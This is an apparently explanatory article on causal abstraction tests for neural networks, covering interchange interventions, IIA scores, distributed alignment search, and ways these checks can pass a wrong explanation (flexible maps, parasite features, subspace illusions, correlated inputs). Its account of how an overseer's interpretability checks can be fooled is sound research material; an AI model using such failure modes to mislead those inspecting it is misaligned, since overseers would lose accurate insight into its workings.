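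- Intervene on the detailed model, recompute it and translate the resulting state with τ.
- Translate the intervention with ω and carry it out on the simpler model.

If L[i] is the state of the detailed model after intervention i, and H[j] is the state of the simpler model after intervention j, then τ(L[i]) must equal H[ω(i)] for every allowed intervention i. For example, suppose we give Network A the input (0,0,0) and set h2 to 1. Then h1 is 0 and the output is 1, which translates to P = 0, Q = 1 and y = 1. Giving the simpler model the same input and setting Q to 1 gives the same state.

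Rubenstein and colleagues stated this requirement in 2017 for probabilistic models, where the two routes must lead to the same distribution over states. They called a simpler model that meets this requirement an exact transformation of the detailed one.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate the definition with 99 people voting on a proposal after a campaign has run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each vote. The simpler model divides the voters into three groups of 33, whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way. It has a variable for the number of yes votes in each group and another for whether the proposal passed. The two routes agree if the campaign can intervene only on the advertisements. If it could also change a single person's vote, it would be unclear which intervention on the simpler model ω should map that change to, because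 the simpler model has no variable for individual voters. Whether a simpler model is adequate therefore depends on which interventions matter to the person using it.

### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformations are too easy to find. A suitable probability distribution can hide a difference between two models. Choosing ω separately from τ can also hide differences between the interventions that each model allows. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a case in which the simpler model has lost a causal relation but still counts as an exact transformation, with the same allowed interventions.

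The same weakness lets us pass off our simpler model as a description of Network B. If we allow only interventions that set the three inputs, and let τ compute Q from x2 and x3 while ignoring h2, the two routes agree on all eight inputs even though we haven't tested any hidden unit.

Beckers and Halpern therefore define a series of stricter relations. In an *abstraction*, τ determines ω. As *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the rule, setting X to x corresponds to setting Y to y only if τ maps the detailed model's states with X = x onto exactly the simpler model's states with Y = y. A *strong abstraction* also requires every intervention on the simpler model to have a counterpart in the detailed one. This rules out the trick with Network B, because if τ computes Q from x2 and x3, no intervention on the network corresponds to setting Q while leaving x2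 and x3 alone.

A *constructive abstraction* is a strong abstraction in which the value of each variable in the simpler model depends only on its own group of variables in the detailed model, and these groups do not overlap. Beckers and Halpern expect this kind of abstraction to be the most useful in practice. Geiger and colleagues adapt it to networks by letting some neurons belong to no group and leaving the map from activations to values undefined where activations have no meaning in the simpler model. This alignment map is a claim about where the network stores each variable.

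Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that a constructive abstraction need not keep every connection between groups of neurons. A network in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer can have a very sparse model as its abstraction, because many connections may make no difference to the model's variables.

According to *Causal Abstraction*, every alignment consists of dropping some variables, merging groups of others, and merging values that the simpler model treats alike. The last step needs care, as the paper's example shows. A small network outputs the larger of two numbers, x1 and x2. Two hidden units hold x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, with negative results replaced by zero, and a third holds x1 + x2. The output is half the sum of all three. Geiger and colleagues reduce this network to a model with a single yes-or-no variable,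 whether x1 is at least as large as x2, which selects the number to output.

The reduced model gives the right output for every pair of numbers. But suppose the inputs are 1 and 5, and we set the first two hidden units to 3 and 0, the values they take when the inputs are 5 and 2. The network then outputs 4.5, while the reduced model, with its variable set to "yes", outputs 1. The hidden units carry the size of the difference as well as its sign, and the network uses both. So the reduced model is not a constructive abstraction if we can intervene on those units, although the paper presents it as one. Beckers and Halpern warn against a similar mistake, replacing several variables with their sum when settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

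All these relations either hold or fail, but trained networks rarely match a simple model perfectly. An *approximate abstraction* therefore measures the distance between the results of the two routes. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest distance over all interventions. Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose a measure of similarity, a probability for each intervention and a way to summarise the results, such as an average.

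### Swapping activations between inputs

Most of the values a neuron's activation could take correspond to nothing in the simpler model, so researchers usually set neurons to values that they take on some real input. An interchange intervention uses two inputs, called the base and the source. We run the network on the source and record the activations of the chosen neurons. Then we run it on the base with those neurons fixed at the recorded values. We do the same with the corresponding variable of the simpler model and compare the two outputs.

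The 2021 paper explains this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that certain hidden units store the sum of the first two. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, replacing those units' values in the base run with their values from the source run gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the units stored only the first number, the result would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Without the swap, the output is 6 in both cases, so only the swap distinguishes the two hypotheses.

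To prove that a model is a constructive abstraction, we have to test every combination of inputs. Geiger and colleagues do this for a network they built by hand for the shape-matching task, and it passes every test. The network has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and 531,441 combinations when two variables take their values from different sources. A language model has far too many inputs for this, so researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share for which the network's output matches the causal model's.

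That share is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Let f(b; h ← s) be the network's output on base b with the units h set to their values on source s. Let g(b; V ← s) be the simpler model's output on b with the variable V set to its value on s. For a set D of pairs,

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[f(b; h ← s) = g(b; V ← s)],

where the sum runs over the pairs (b, s) in D, and 1[…] is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is simply the share of inputs on which the two outputs agree.

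### The scores of Networks A and B

Each network has eight inputs, so there are 64 pairs of a base and a source for each hidden unit. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs for which the network's output on the base, without a swap, equals the simpler model's prediction.

| Swap | Network A | Network B | No swap (either network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, standing for P | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 | 40 of 64 |
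| h2, standing for Q | 64 of 64 | 60 of 64 | 52 of 64 |
| Total | 128 of 128 (100%) | 124 of 128 (96.9%) | 92 of 128 (71.9%) |

All four failures in Network B occur when the source is (1,1,1) and x1 is 0 in the base. With the base (0,0,0), for example, the simpler model predicts an output of 1 after the swap, because x2 and x3 are both 1 on the source, which makes Q 1. But h1 suppresses h2 on the source, so the swap sets h2 to 0 and the network outputs 0.

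Under the strict definition, the simpler model is not a constructive abstraction of Network B. No alignment map can give h2 a consistent meaning, because h2 = 0 has to mean Q = 0 on (0,0,0) but Q = 1 on (1,1,1). The model's largest error is as large as possible, since some swaps give 0 where it predicts 1, but its average error is close to zero.

The average is misleading here because the failures all involve the input that the overseer wants explained. Someone who dismisses the missing 3.1 per cent as noise will conclude that Network B works like Network A, and will wrongly say that x2 and x3 helped to cause the output on (1,1,1). If the sample leaves out (1,1,1) as a source, the score rises to 100 per cent. An overseer who cares about one output should check the swaps that use its input as a source, even when the overall score is high. The score also needs a baseline, since leaving the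 network unchanged already scores 71.9 per cent in this example.

A model can score perfectly and still give the wrong actual causes. Suppose we drop Q and use the model P = x1 and y = P OR (x2 AND x3), with P standing for h1. This is a constructive abstraction of both networks. On (1,1,1), its actual causes among the inputs are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, but the only one in Network B is {x1}. The model describes P correctly, but it has no variable for h2, which we had to hold at 0 to show that x1 alone was a cause.

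### The first demonstration on trained networks

Geiger and colleagues first demonstrated the whole method in a 2021 paper, using the swapping technique from a paper published the year before. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their examples came from MQNLI, a collection whose sentences combine quantifiers, negation and modifiers, as in "every baker eats no bread". An algorithm had labelled these examples by comparing corresponding words in the two sentences, then corresponding phrases, then the whole sentences. That algorithm gave the researchers a detailed causal model to look for in the network.

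They trained two networks on a deliberately small set of examples. One was based on BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The other was a BiLSTM, an older design that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, and it started from random weights. Both labelled over 99 per cent of their training examples correctly, but on new examples the BERT-based network got 88.5 per cent right and the BiLSTM 46.3 per cent.

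BERT might have done better because it had learned to compare phrases as the algorithm does. To test this, Geiger and colleagues wrote a simplified causal model for each step of the algorithm. One of these models computes the relation between the two object phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", and uses it to determine the final label. They searched BERT for activations where swapping had the effects this model predicted. BERT partly implemented the algorithm's structure, but the BiLSTM did not.

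*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced IIA, followed up on this partial success. It proposed to teach BERT the missing structure by making interchange interventions part of its training. This turns the test into a way to build networks that match a chosen causal model.

The 2021 paper also explains why swaps give better evidence than probes. A probe is a small program trained to read some fact from a network's activations. It may succeed even if the network never uses that fact, and the paper includes a small example network in which this happens. A swap changes the output only if later parts of the network use the swapped activations.

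### Variables spread over many neurons

So far, each variable has had its own neurons, but trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also help represent other variables. Suppose a version of Network A has two neurons, n1 = (P + Q)/√2 and n2 = (Q − P)/√2, which hold P and Q in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. (*Causal Abstraction* has a similar example with a 20-degree rotation.) If the base is (0,0,0), the source is (1,0,0), and we swap only n1, the two neurons encode P = 0.5 and Q = 0.5, which corresponds to no state of the simpler model. If we first rotate the coordinates back, we can swap P without changing Q.

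Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the necessary turn from data. The researcher chooses a causal model, one of its variables V, a place in the network and a number of dimensions k. DAS looks for k perpendicular directions in the space of activations, which form the columns of a matrix R. If h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, the swap replaces h_b with

h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b).

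This gives the base activations the source's values along the k directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. Each neuron's new value depends partly on its old one, so the swap does not simply set neurons to constants. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory of causal abstraction to cover such interventions.

DAS starts with random directions and improves them by gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each reduce a measure of error called the loss. The network's own weights stay fixed. The loss is

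loss(R) = Σ CE(f(b; R ← s), g(b; V ← s)),

where the sum runs over the training pairs. The cross-entropy CE is large when the network, after the swap, gives a low probability to the answer that the simpler model predicts. Researchers then measure IIA on pairs that they did not use in training. To find several variables at once, DAS learns a full rotation and gives each variable its own set of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds that the remaining coordinates should hold only activity that has no effect on the network's behaviour.

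*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reported perfect alignments on two tasks. On the shape-matching task, also called hierarchical equality, DAS found variables for whether the two members of a pair are equal. The other task involved lexical entailment, or whether one word implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog". Further analysis showed that the activations for entailment, unlike those for equality, could be split into parts that represented the identity of each word. The perfect alignment for entailment therefore did not show that the network stored the relation as a single fact, because swapping the identities of both words also transfers the relation between them.

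In the original method, researchers had to try different values of k, the number of dimensions, by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version that learns k during training, and applies that version to the language model Alpaca.

No change of coordinates can make the simpler model fit Network B. The inputs (1,0,0) and (1,1,1) produce the same hidden values, although Q is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Because the hidden values don't distinguish these inputs, a swap can't transfer the difference in Q, so at least four of the 64 swaps for Q must fail. In larger networks, which usually carry much more information about the input from layer to layer, the risk is instead that an unrestricted map can fit almost any algorithm.

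### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS in *Arithmetic in the Wild* to find out how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier research found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so the model might move six steps round the circle. Or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. Both methods give the same answer to every question, so, as with Networks A and B, we cannot tell from the outputs alone which one the model uses.

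The researchers asked the model about months, weekdays and hours, and also gave it ordinary sums. They applied DAS separately to the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. A typical test uses "two months after April" as the base and "six months after October" as the source. Replacing the base's starting month with the source's should produce December, which is two months after October.

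IIA for both the starting month and the number to add was above 95 per cent just before the block of neurons in layer 18. Just after it, IIA for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and IIA for the answer was 100 per cent. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, which suggests that the model combines the two numbers in that block in every task.

These scores show where the model combines the numbers, but not whether it uses the circle. To find out, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between tasks. Activations from "6 + 8 =" should turn the answer to a question about months into February. Swaps from ordinary sums gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time in all three tasks. For months, they did so about as often as the model answers correctly without a swap. In the other direction, activations from "six months after August"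 should make the model complete a sum with 14. The model gave the predicted answer in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month.

The best evidence comes from questions that have the same answer but different sums. Sums of 3 and 15 both give March, yet activations from such questions made the model output different numbers. If the model only moved round a circle of twelve months, we would not expect it to distinguish 3 from 15 at this stage. The swaps also help explain the model's errors. On the month questions it got wrong, it had still computed the right sum in 63 per cent of the swaps, so many of its mistakes came from converting the sum to a month.

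Feucht and colleagues then identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of those in the block, that write strongly to the directions DAS had found for the answers to ordinary sums. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the others in the block to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. This supports the DAS results because setting whole neurons to zero does not require a learned rotation, although the researchers had used one to choose them.

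Together, these tests are good evidence that Llama adds first and converts afterwards. The swaps between tasks succeed well below 100 per cent of the time, so the simpler model is at best an approximate abstraction. The tests cover only one language model and only questions that require addition, and they do not show how Llama turns 14 into February.

### Finding the right place to look

DAS needs a separate search for each place where the network might store a variable. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reduces the computation this takes by comparing how swaps change the output. It records the average change in the output from swapping each variable of the simpler model, and does the same for each candidate place in the network. Swaps that stand for the same variable should have similar effects.

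PLOT then matches variables to places using optimal transport, a method for moving one set of quantities onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty for matching a variable to a place is the difference between their recorded effects. The result is a table of weights showing how closely each place matches each variable. PLOT combines the places with the largest weights into a single intervention, using a second set of pairs to choose how many places to include and how strongly to change them. It measures IIA on a third set. For a large network, PLOT first matches whole layers and then searches only within the best ones. Researchers can also stop after choosing the layer and use DAS to find the directions inside it.

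On the hierarchical equality task, PLOT reached an average IIA of 99.3 per cent in about 4 seconds, while DAS reached 99.7 per cent in 184 seconds. PLOT intervened on the original neurons and DAS on rotated directions, so two different interventions in the same network can both score nearly perfectly. On the addition of four-bit binary numbers, PLOT followed by DAS matched the 99.1 per cent of a full DAS search in 15 seconds instead of 55. The best version of PLOT without DAS reached 93.6 per cent.

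Chang and colleagues also used a multiple-choice task from MIB, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller and colleagues. The language model Gemma-2-2B reads a statement such as "The sky is blue", a question about the colour and four options. The simpler causal model finds the position of the right option, then looks up its symbol, such as B. In the table, masking means learning which features to swap. These can be single neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or sparse autoencoder features.

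| Method | IIA for position (%) | IIA for symbol (%) | Average (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DAS | 92.2 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 510 |
| PLOT, then DAS | 88.1 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 25 |
| PLOT, principal components | 76.4 | 95.8 | 86.1 | 68 |
| Masking, principal components | 77.0 | 94.4 | 85.7 | 15 |
| Masking, sparse autoencoder | 71.3 | 79.9 | 75.6 | 15 |
| Masking, single neurons | 78.8 | 66.1 | 72.5 | 14 |

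PLOT is most useful as a guide for DAS. The combination is about 20 times faster than a full search and loses only two percentage points. PLOT alone does hardly better than masking with principal components and takes more than four times as long. Full DAS finds the position most reliably, but two methods that need less compute do better on the symbol. The methods also sometimes find the same variable in different places. In one run, full DAS found the symbol in layer 20 and PLOT found it in layer 24.

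For the two smaller tasks, Chang and colleagues deal with easy pairs by giving equal total weight to the pairs whose swap changes the variable and the pairs whose swap leaves it the same. For h2 in Network B, the score would be 21 of 24 on the first kind and 39 of 40 on the second, an average of 92.5 per cent instead of 93.8, which makes the fault slightly more visible. Chang and colleagues warn that a high IIA supports a match only on the pairs tested and does not establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

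### Other methods as special cases

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues argue that most methods for interpreting networks test a causal abstraction and differ mainly in how much the simpler model contains. LIME compares only inputs and outputs, so its model has no intermediate variables and cannot distinguish Network A from Network B. Causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through a given component, adds one variable between input and output. Ablation and circuit analysis, which disable parts of the network, need only a variable for whether those parts are working. They can show that the network uses a part, but not what the part represents. Sparse autoencoders, principal components and DAS are different ways to choose coordinates before testing a model. Steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction to change a model's behaviour,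 also fits the theory, but it may use activations that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues therefore warn that successful steering can show how to control a network without showing how it normally reaches its answers.

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) show that exact transformations, constructive abstractions and the versions of abstraction based on swaps and rotations all follow from one general equation, but note that researchers have not agreed on which version suits which purpose. They also propose a stricter relation, in which each equation of the simpler model must correspond to a particular part of the detailed one. Existing tests compare only the two models' behavior under intervention. Lorenz and Tull do not establish how often the usual examples of abstraction would meet the stricter requirement.

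## Can these tests find an algorithm that the network does not use?

An interchange intervention needs an alignment map. The maps so far have been simple ones that pick out particular neurons or, in DAS, directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction does not require maps to be this simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allows any invertible function of a layer's activations. It proves that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task. If an overseer allows such maps, a perfect IIA is no evidence of how the network works.

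### Fitting the wrong model to Network B

The simpler model with P = x1, Q = x2 AND x3 and y = P OR Q failed some of the swaps for Q in Network B. No change of coordinates could fix this, because the hidden units don't distinguish (1,0,0) from (1,1,1). Suppose we add a third hidden unit, h3 = 4x1 + 2x2 + x3, which gives each input a different number from 0 to 7 and has no effect on the output. An unrestricted map can now make the simpler model pass, even though the model is as wrong as before, since h1 still suppresses h2.

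The map replaces h1, h2 and h3 with new coordinates p, q and r, which stand for P, Q and everything else. It sets all three to the input's number. Take the base (0,0,0) and the source (1,1,1). The model predicts that swapping Q will give an output of 1. The base has coordinates 0, 0, 0 and the source has 7, 7, 7, so swapping q gives 0, 7, 0. No input produces these coordinates, so we can choose which hidden state the map turns them back into. We choose one with h1 = 1, and the network then outputs 1, as predicted.

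There are 504 such mixtures, counting those that take P and Q from different sources. For each one, we look up the model's prediction, set h1 to it and h2 to 0, and give h3 a value that no other state uses, which keeps the map invertible. If the base and source are the same input, the map restores the original hidden state and the network runs as usual. With this map, every swap succeeds. By changing only the predictions we look up, we can make the same method work for a model that nobody would propose. That model checks whether the input has an odd number of ones, then works out x3 from x1, x2 and the answer.

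The general proof repeats this layer by layer. The map makes every new coordinate identify the whole hidden state, so we can read a variable's value from its own coordinate. We can tell from a mixture which runs it came from, and the map sends it to a hidden state from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. A spare coordinate in each layer records the earlier variables. Because the map contains the algorithm, the network only has to preserve its input and be able to give every answer.

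### What the five assumptions cost

The theorem assumes the following:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, so that we could in principle number them. Text and digital images satisfy this, but a network that accepts any real number does not.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Networks A and B both violate this, and so can any network with narrow layers or with units that replace negative numbers with zero. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the design behind most language models) satisfies it with probability 1 when its weights are random, if we ignore rounding. They also found no violations in their own small networks.
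- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it. A language model with a very large vocabulary may have words that it can never rank first, though earlier research suggests that this is rare in practice.
- The network has room for the algorithm. It needs at least one neuron for each variable, in the right order, and a spare one in every layer. This excludes algorithms with more successive steps than the network has layers.
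- The network gives the right answer on every input. Few trained networks do.

The proof also treats activations as real numbers, so there is always an unused hidden state for the next mixture. A computer stores only finitely many values, so the theorem applies to an idealised network. It shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

### High scores on untrained networks

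Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map to find out what training can achieve in practice. With the identity map, they left the neurons as they are and searched for the best ones to swap, adding one at a time. Linear maps rotate the activations, as DAS does. The non-linear maps are reversible residual networks, whose inputs we can always recover from their outputs. Adding layers or width makes these maps more complex.

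They began with hierarchical equality, the task of judging whether two pairs are alike, and a small network that solves it almost perfectly. With linear maps, IIA for the obvious algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. A researcher might conclude that the network has finished with the two comparisons by then. With non-linear maps, the fall disappeared and IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights, in the best of five runs. (This network's inputs are real numbers, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it.)

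A flexible map does not automatically score well. One algorithm, which copies the first of the four items and then computes the answer in a single step, had an IIA near 50 per cent under every map, about what guessing would give if the two answers are equally common. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible networks, since the hidden layers do seem to contain the first item.

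The experiments with language models are more worrying. In the indirect-object task, a sentence introduces two people, and one of them gives something to the other. If the two people are Kristi and Juana, for example, the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, intervening in the middle layer.

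With random weights, models of every size reached near-perfect IIA. The two smallest, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learn the task, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them. These two scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training made the two models' activations so uniform that the map struggled to recover the necessary information. This would fit the proof, in which the map needs only a record of the input.

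The results for the 410-million-parameter model, which begins to learn the task at about step 3,000, show how much depends on the map:

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Nearly perfect only in the fully trained model |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Reaches a perfect score as training advances |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | High from the start, with a dip at step 1,000 |
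| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |

The theorem does not cover models that fail the task. No algorithm that solves a task can be an abstraction of a network that gives wrong answers, because their outputs have to agree when nobody intervenes. IIA can still be high for such a network. When the base and source are different inputs, the map can make the mixed activations produce the right answer, but when they are the same input, it has to return the network's own activations, which produce the wrong answer. Papers that report IIA should therefore also report the network's ordinary accuracy, as Sutter and colleagues do. An IIA far above that accuracy suggests that the map has learned the task.

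### Which maps should an overseer allow?

Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and more flexible maps the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated way. There is evidence that networks do this; for example, language models seem to arrange numbers along a helix. But a map flexible enough to find every such arrangement can also find variables that are not there.

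One check is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. The eight-layer map fails this check on the indirect-object task because it does equally well on the untrained and trained networks. The linear map passes because its score rises roughly in step with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot justify it formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even linear maps may partly learn the task themselves.

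Another idea is to penalise complex maps. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful probe may learn a fact itself instead of reading it from the activations. They proposed several corrections, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise or how long a description it needs, but never agreed on one. A penalty can rank maps, but somebody still has to decide how many points of IIA justify adding a layer to the map. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

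Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recount that early answers required only a mapping between the system's states and the computation's states. "Triviality arguments" then persuaded many philosophers that this requirement was too weak, because almost any system would count as carrying out almost any computation if the mapping could be chosen freely. An influential remedy was to require the causal relations to match as well. The theorem shows that this isn't enough if any mapping is still allowed.

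Geiger, Harding and Icard also give an example with a very small map. The first circuit has four inputs, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if the first two are equal, B2 is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if B1 equals B2. In the second circuit, D1 is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four, and the output copies D2, so D1 has no effect on it. The map renames D1 as B1 and defines B2 to be 1 when D1 equals D2. We can recover D1 and D2 from B1 and B2, and under this map the second circuit behaves exactly like the first. To change B1 without changing B2, we have to change D1 and D2 together, and the output changes because D2 does.

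They use this to show that we can divide one system into variables in different ways, depending on which operations we treat as basic. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between two models under interventions does not show where the detailed model represents each variable of the simpler one. The two-step description of the one-step circuit misleads an engineer who can set D1 and D2 separately, because it suggests that D1 contributes to the output.

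Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that questions about admissible mappings are best studied alongside generalisation and prediction. The results from Pythia partly support them. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, so the map had not learned a general rule for handling the two names. But the near-perfect scores on untrained models also came from examples held out of the map's training. New examples of the same kind are therefore too easy a test. The test examples have to differ from the training examples in a way that matters to the proposed algorithm, and the researcher has to decide which differences matter.

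Another safeguard is to check whether the swaps produce unusual activations. In the proof, every mixture goes to a hidden state that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls a departure from normal activations pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, and harmless if it changes only activity that has no effect on the rest of the network. Rejecting unusual activations would block the construction in the proof, but it would not block every false fit, even if all the maps were linear.

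### The subspace illusion

In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a false fit that needs only a linear map. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that it combines two perpendicular directions in activation space. Activations along the first direction differ between inputs but have no effect on the output, while activations along the second could affect the output but are the same on every input.

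Suppose neuron n1 is −1 on the base and 1 on the source, and no later neuron uses it. Neuron n2 is 0 on both, but raising it would push the output one way and lowering it would push the output the other way. Swapping either neuron alone doesn't change the output. Suppose DAS chooses the direction halfway between them, (1, 1)/√2. The base activations (−1, 0) and source activations (1, 0) differ by √2 along this direction, so the swap adds (1, 1) to the base, which gives (0, 1). This raises n2, and the output changes as if the network had used the information in n1.

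Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion because the swap depends on a direction that the rest of the network ignores. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can also lie partly in such a direction. For example, if the network stores a variable in n1 and later layers read the sum n1 + n2, changing n1 alone changes both the sum and the difference n1 − n2, which later layers ignore. By the same reasoning, n1 would be an illusion, even though the network uses the variable stored there. Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, is an author of both papers.

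Wu and colleagues are right that using an ignored direction does not by itself make a fit false. But we can test for a difference between the two small examples by removing the ignored part of the direction and repeating the swap. In Wu's case, the sum differs between base and source, so the output still changes. In Makelov's case, only n2 is left, and it is 0 on both inputs, so the swap does not change the output. This test is easy when a later layer only adds numbers, but in a deep network it may be hard to tell what later layers ignore. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, the dispute also depends on which definition of causality one uses.

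### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues define a parasite feature as a false variable that combines one direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. A linear map can wrongly combine them even if the network normally uses both, for different purposes.

Their first example is deliberately absurd. They searched the language model Pythia-1B for a variable that makes the verb singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman", as in "The woman next to the counter are". The model handles both gender and number competently, so it should have no such variable. They used a map that rotates all the activations and then applies an invertible linear change to two of the resulting coordinates. Swapping one of those two coordinates between sentences with male and female subjects strongly changed the model's preference for a singular or plural verb.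 Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

They also prove that such a map exists whenever the inputs form tight enough clusters. Let 2δ be the smallest possible gap between the two clusters along the separating direction, and let *s* be the largest difference within one cluster. Let *m* be the furthest push along the steering direction that any input could need to change the output. The map has to stretch the gap between clusters by a factor of *m*/2δ to make a swap between them work. It stretches differences within a cluster by the same factor, so a swap within one cluster pushes the activations by up to *sm*/2δ. This must be smaller than *g*, the least distance between any input's activations and the steering threshold, or swaps that should change nothing might change the output. The condition is therefore

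*g*/*s* > *m*/2δ.

The condition doesn't require the two directions to be related. A similar theorem with stricter assumptions holds for rotations, so the usual form of DAS can have the same problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representation using linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector. A limit like this prevents the stretching but still allows rotations.

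The result about gender and verbs is implausible, but other parasite features can look like reasonable discoveries. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and the benchmark MIB proposed that language models might have a variable for this. Replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Although Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of such sums right, rotations could not align this variable with the model, whereas the slightly more flexible map could.

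Sutter, Yao and colleagues then tried many points in the plane that the map had found. The sums with and without a carry were on opposite sides along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal added or subtracted ten. For comparison, they applied the same map to whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, a variable that Pythia should have. In that case, each group of sentences already lay in the region that produced the matching verb.

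They also removed the plane from Llama's activations altogether. Accuracy on two-digit sums was 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent for the unchanged model and 99.12 per cent on average when they removed random planes. If the model had relied on this plane to carry the one, we would expect a larger fall. Feucht and colleagues caused a larger fall in the same model by setting just 28 neurons to zero.

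This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't need the plane, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama may also represent the carried one in a non-linear way that the map did not capture. Sutter, Yao and colleagues' definition of a parasite feature depends on whether two directions are causally independent, which they admit is hard to define in a deep network. Their diagnosis is most convincing for gender and verb number, because nothing in English grammar would lead the model to connect the two.

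Ordinary inputs can also activate a parasite feature's steering direction. The swapped activations may then look normal, so checking for unusual activations would not reveal the problem. Testing whether the network still works without that direction is more useful in this case.

### Inputs that always agree

A wrong model can pass even with a simple map if the tests use too few inputs. Suppose a network has two inputs, u and v, which are always equal in the data, so that only (0,0) and (1,1) occur. A hidden unit copies u, the output copies the hidden unit, and the network ignores v. A simpler model in which the hidden unit copies v instead would still pass, because u and v never differ in the tests.

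In all four pairs of a base and a source, swapping the hidden unit makes the network output the source's value, as the simpler model predicts, so IIA is 100 per cent. The model also predicts every intermediate value correctly, so it is a valid abstraction as long as only these two inputs count. Yet it gives the wrong cause for the output on (1,1), where u = 1 is an actual cause and v = 1 is not. It also fails on (1,0), which is outside the two inputs. There the network outputs 1 and the model predicts 0.

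One could defend the model by adding the condition that u equals v, since no prediction fails when they are equal. The condition makes the explanation's scope explicit, and some useful explanations do hold only for typical inputs. But people look inside a network partly to find out what it would do on inputs they haven't tried, and this explanation would mislead them whenever u and v differed.

No finite set of tests can rule this out, because another network could always agree on every tested input and differ on an untested one. Here the remedy is to run the network on (1,0). A similar test may be harder to construct for a language model, because two properties of a text can occur together so regularly that it is difficult to write a sensible sentence with only one of them.

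### Causal scrubbing and local consistency

Other tests of a proposed model go wrong in different ways. In causal scrubbing, the researcher again proposes a simpler model and says which part of the network corresponds to each variable. The method then makes only swaps that should not matter if the proposal is right. It replaces the activations for a variable with those from another input on which the variable has the same value, and it replaces the activations of parts that the proposal treats as irrelevant with those from a random input. If the network's average performance gets worse, the proposal has missed something.

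Causal scrubbing also separates the paths from the input to the output and copies any component that lies on several of them, so each path can carry activations from a different input. This makes the method stricter in one respect, because it can test combinations of activations that ordinary swaps cannot produce.

A test for locally consistent abstraction uses a learned, explicit translation from the network's activations to the values of the simpler model's variables. For each step, it checks whether running that step in the network and then translating the result gives the same value as translating first and then running the step in the simpler model. The test does not require tracing an intervention's effect through to the output.

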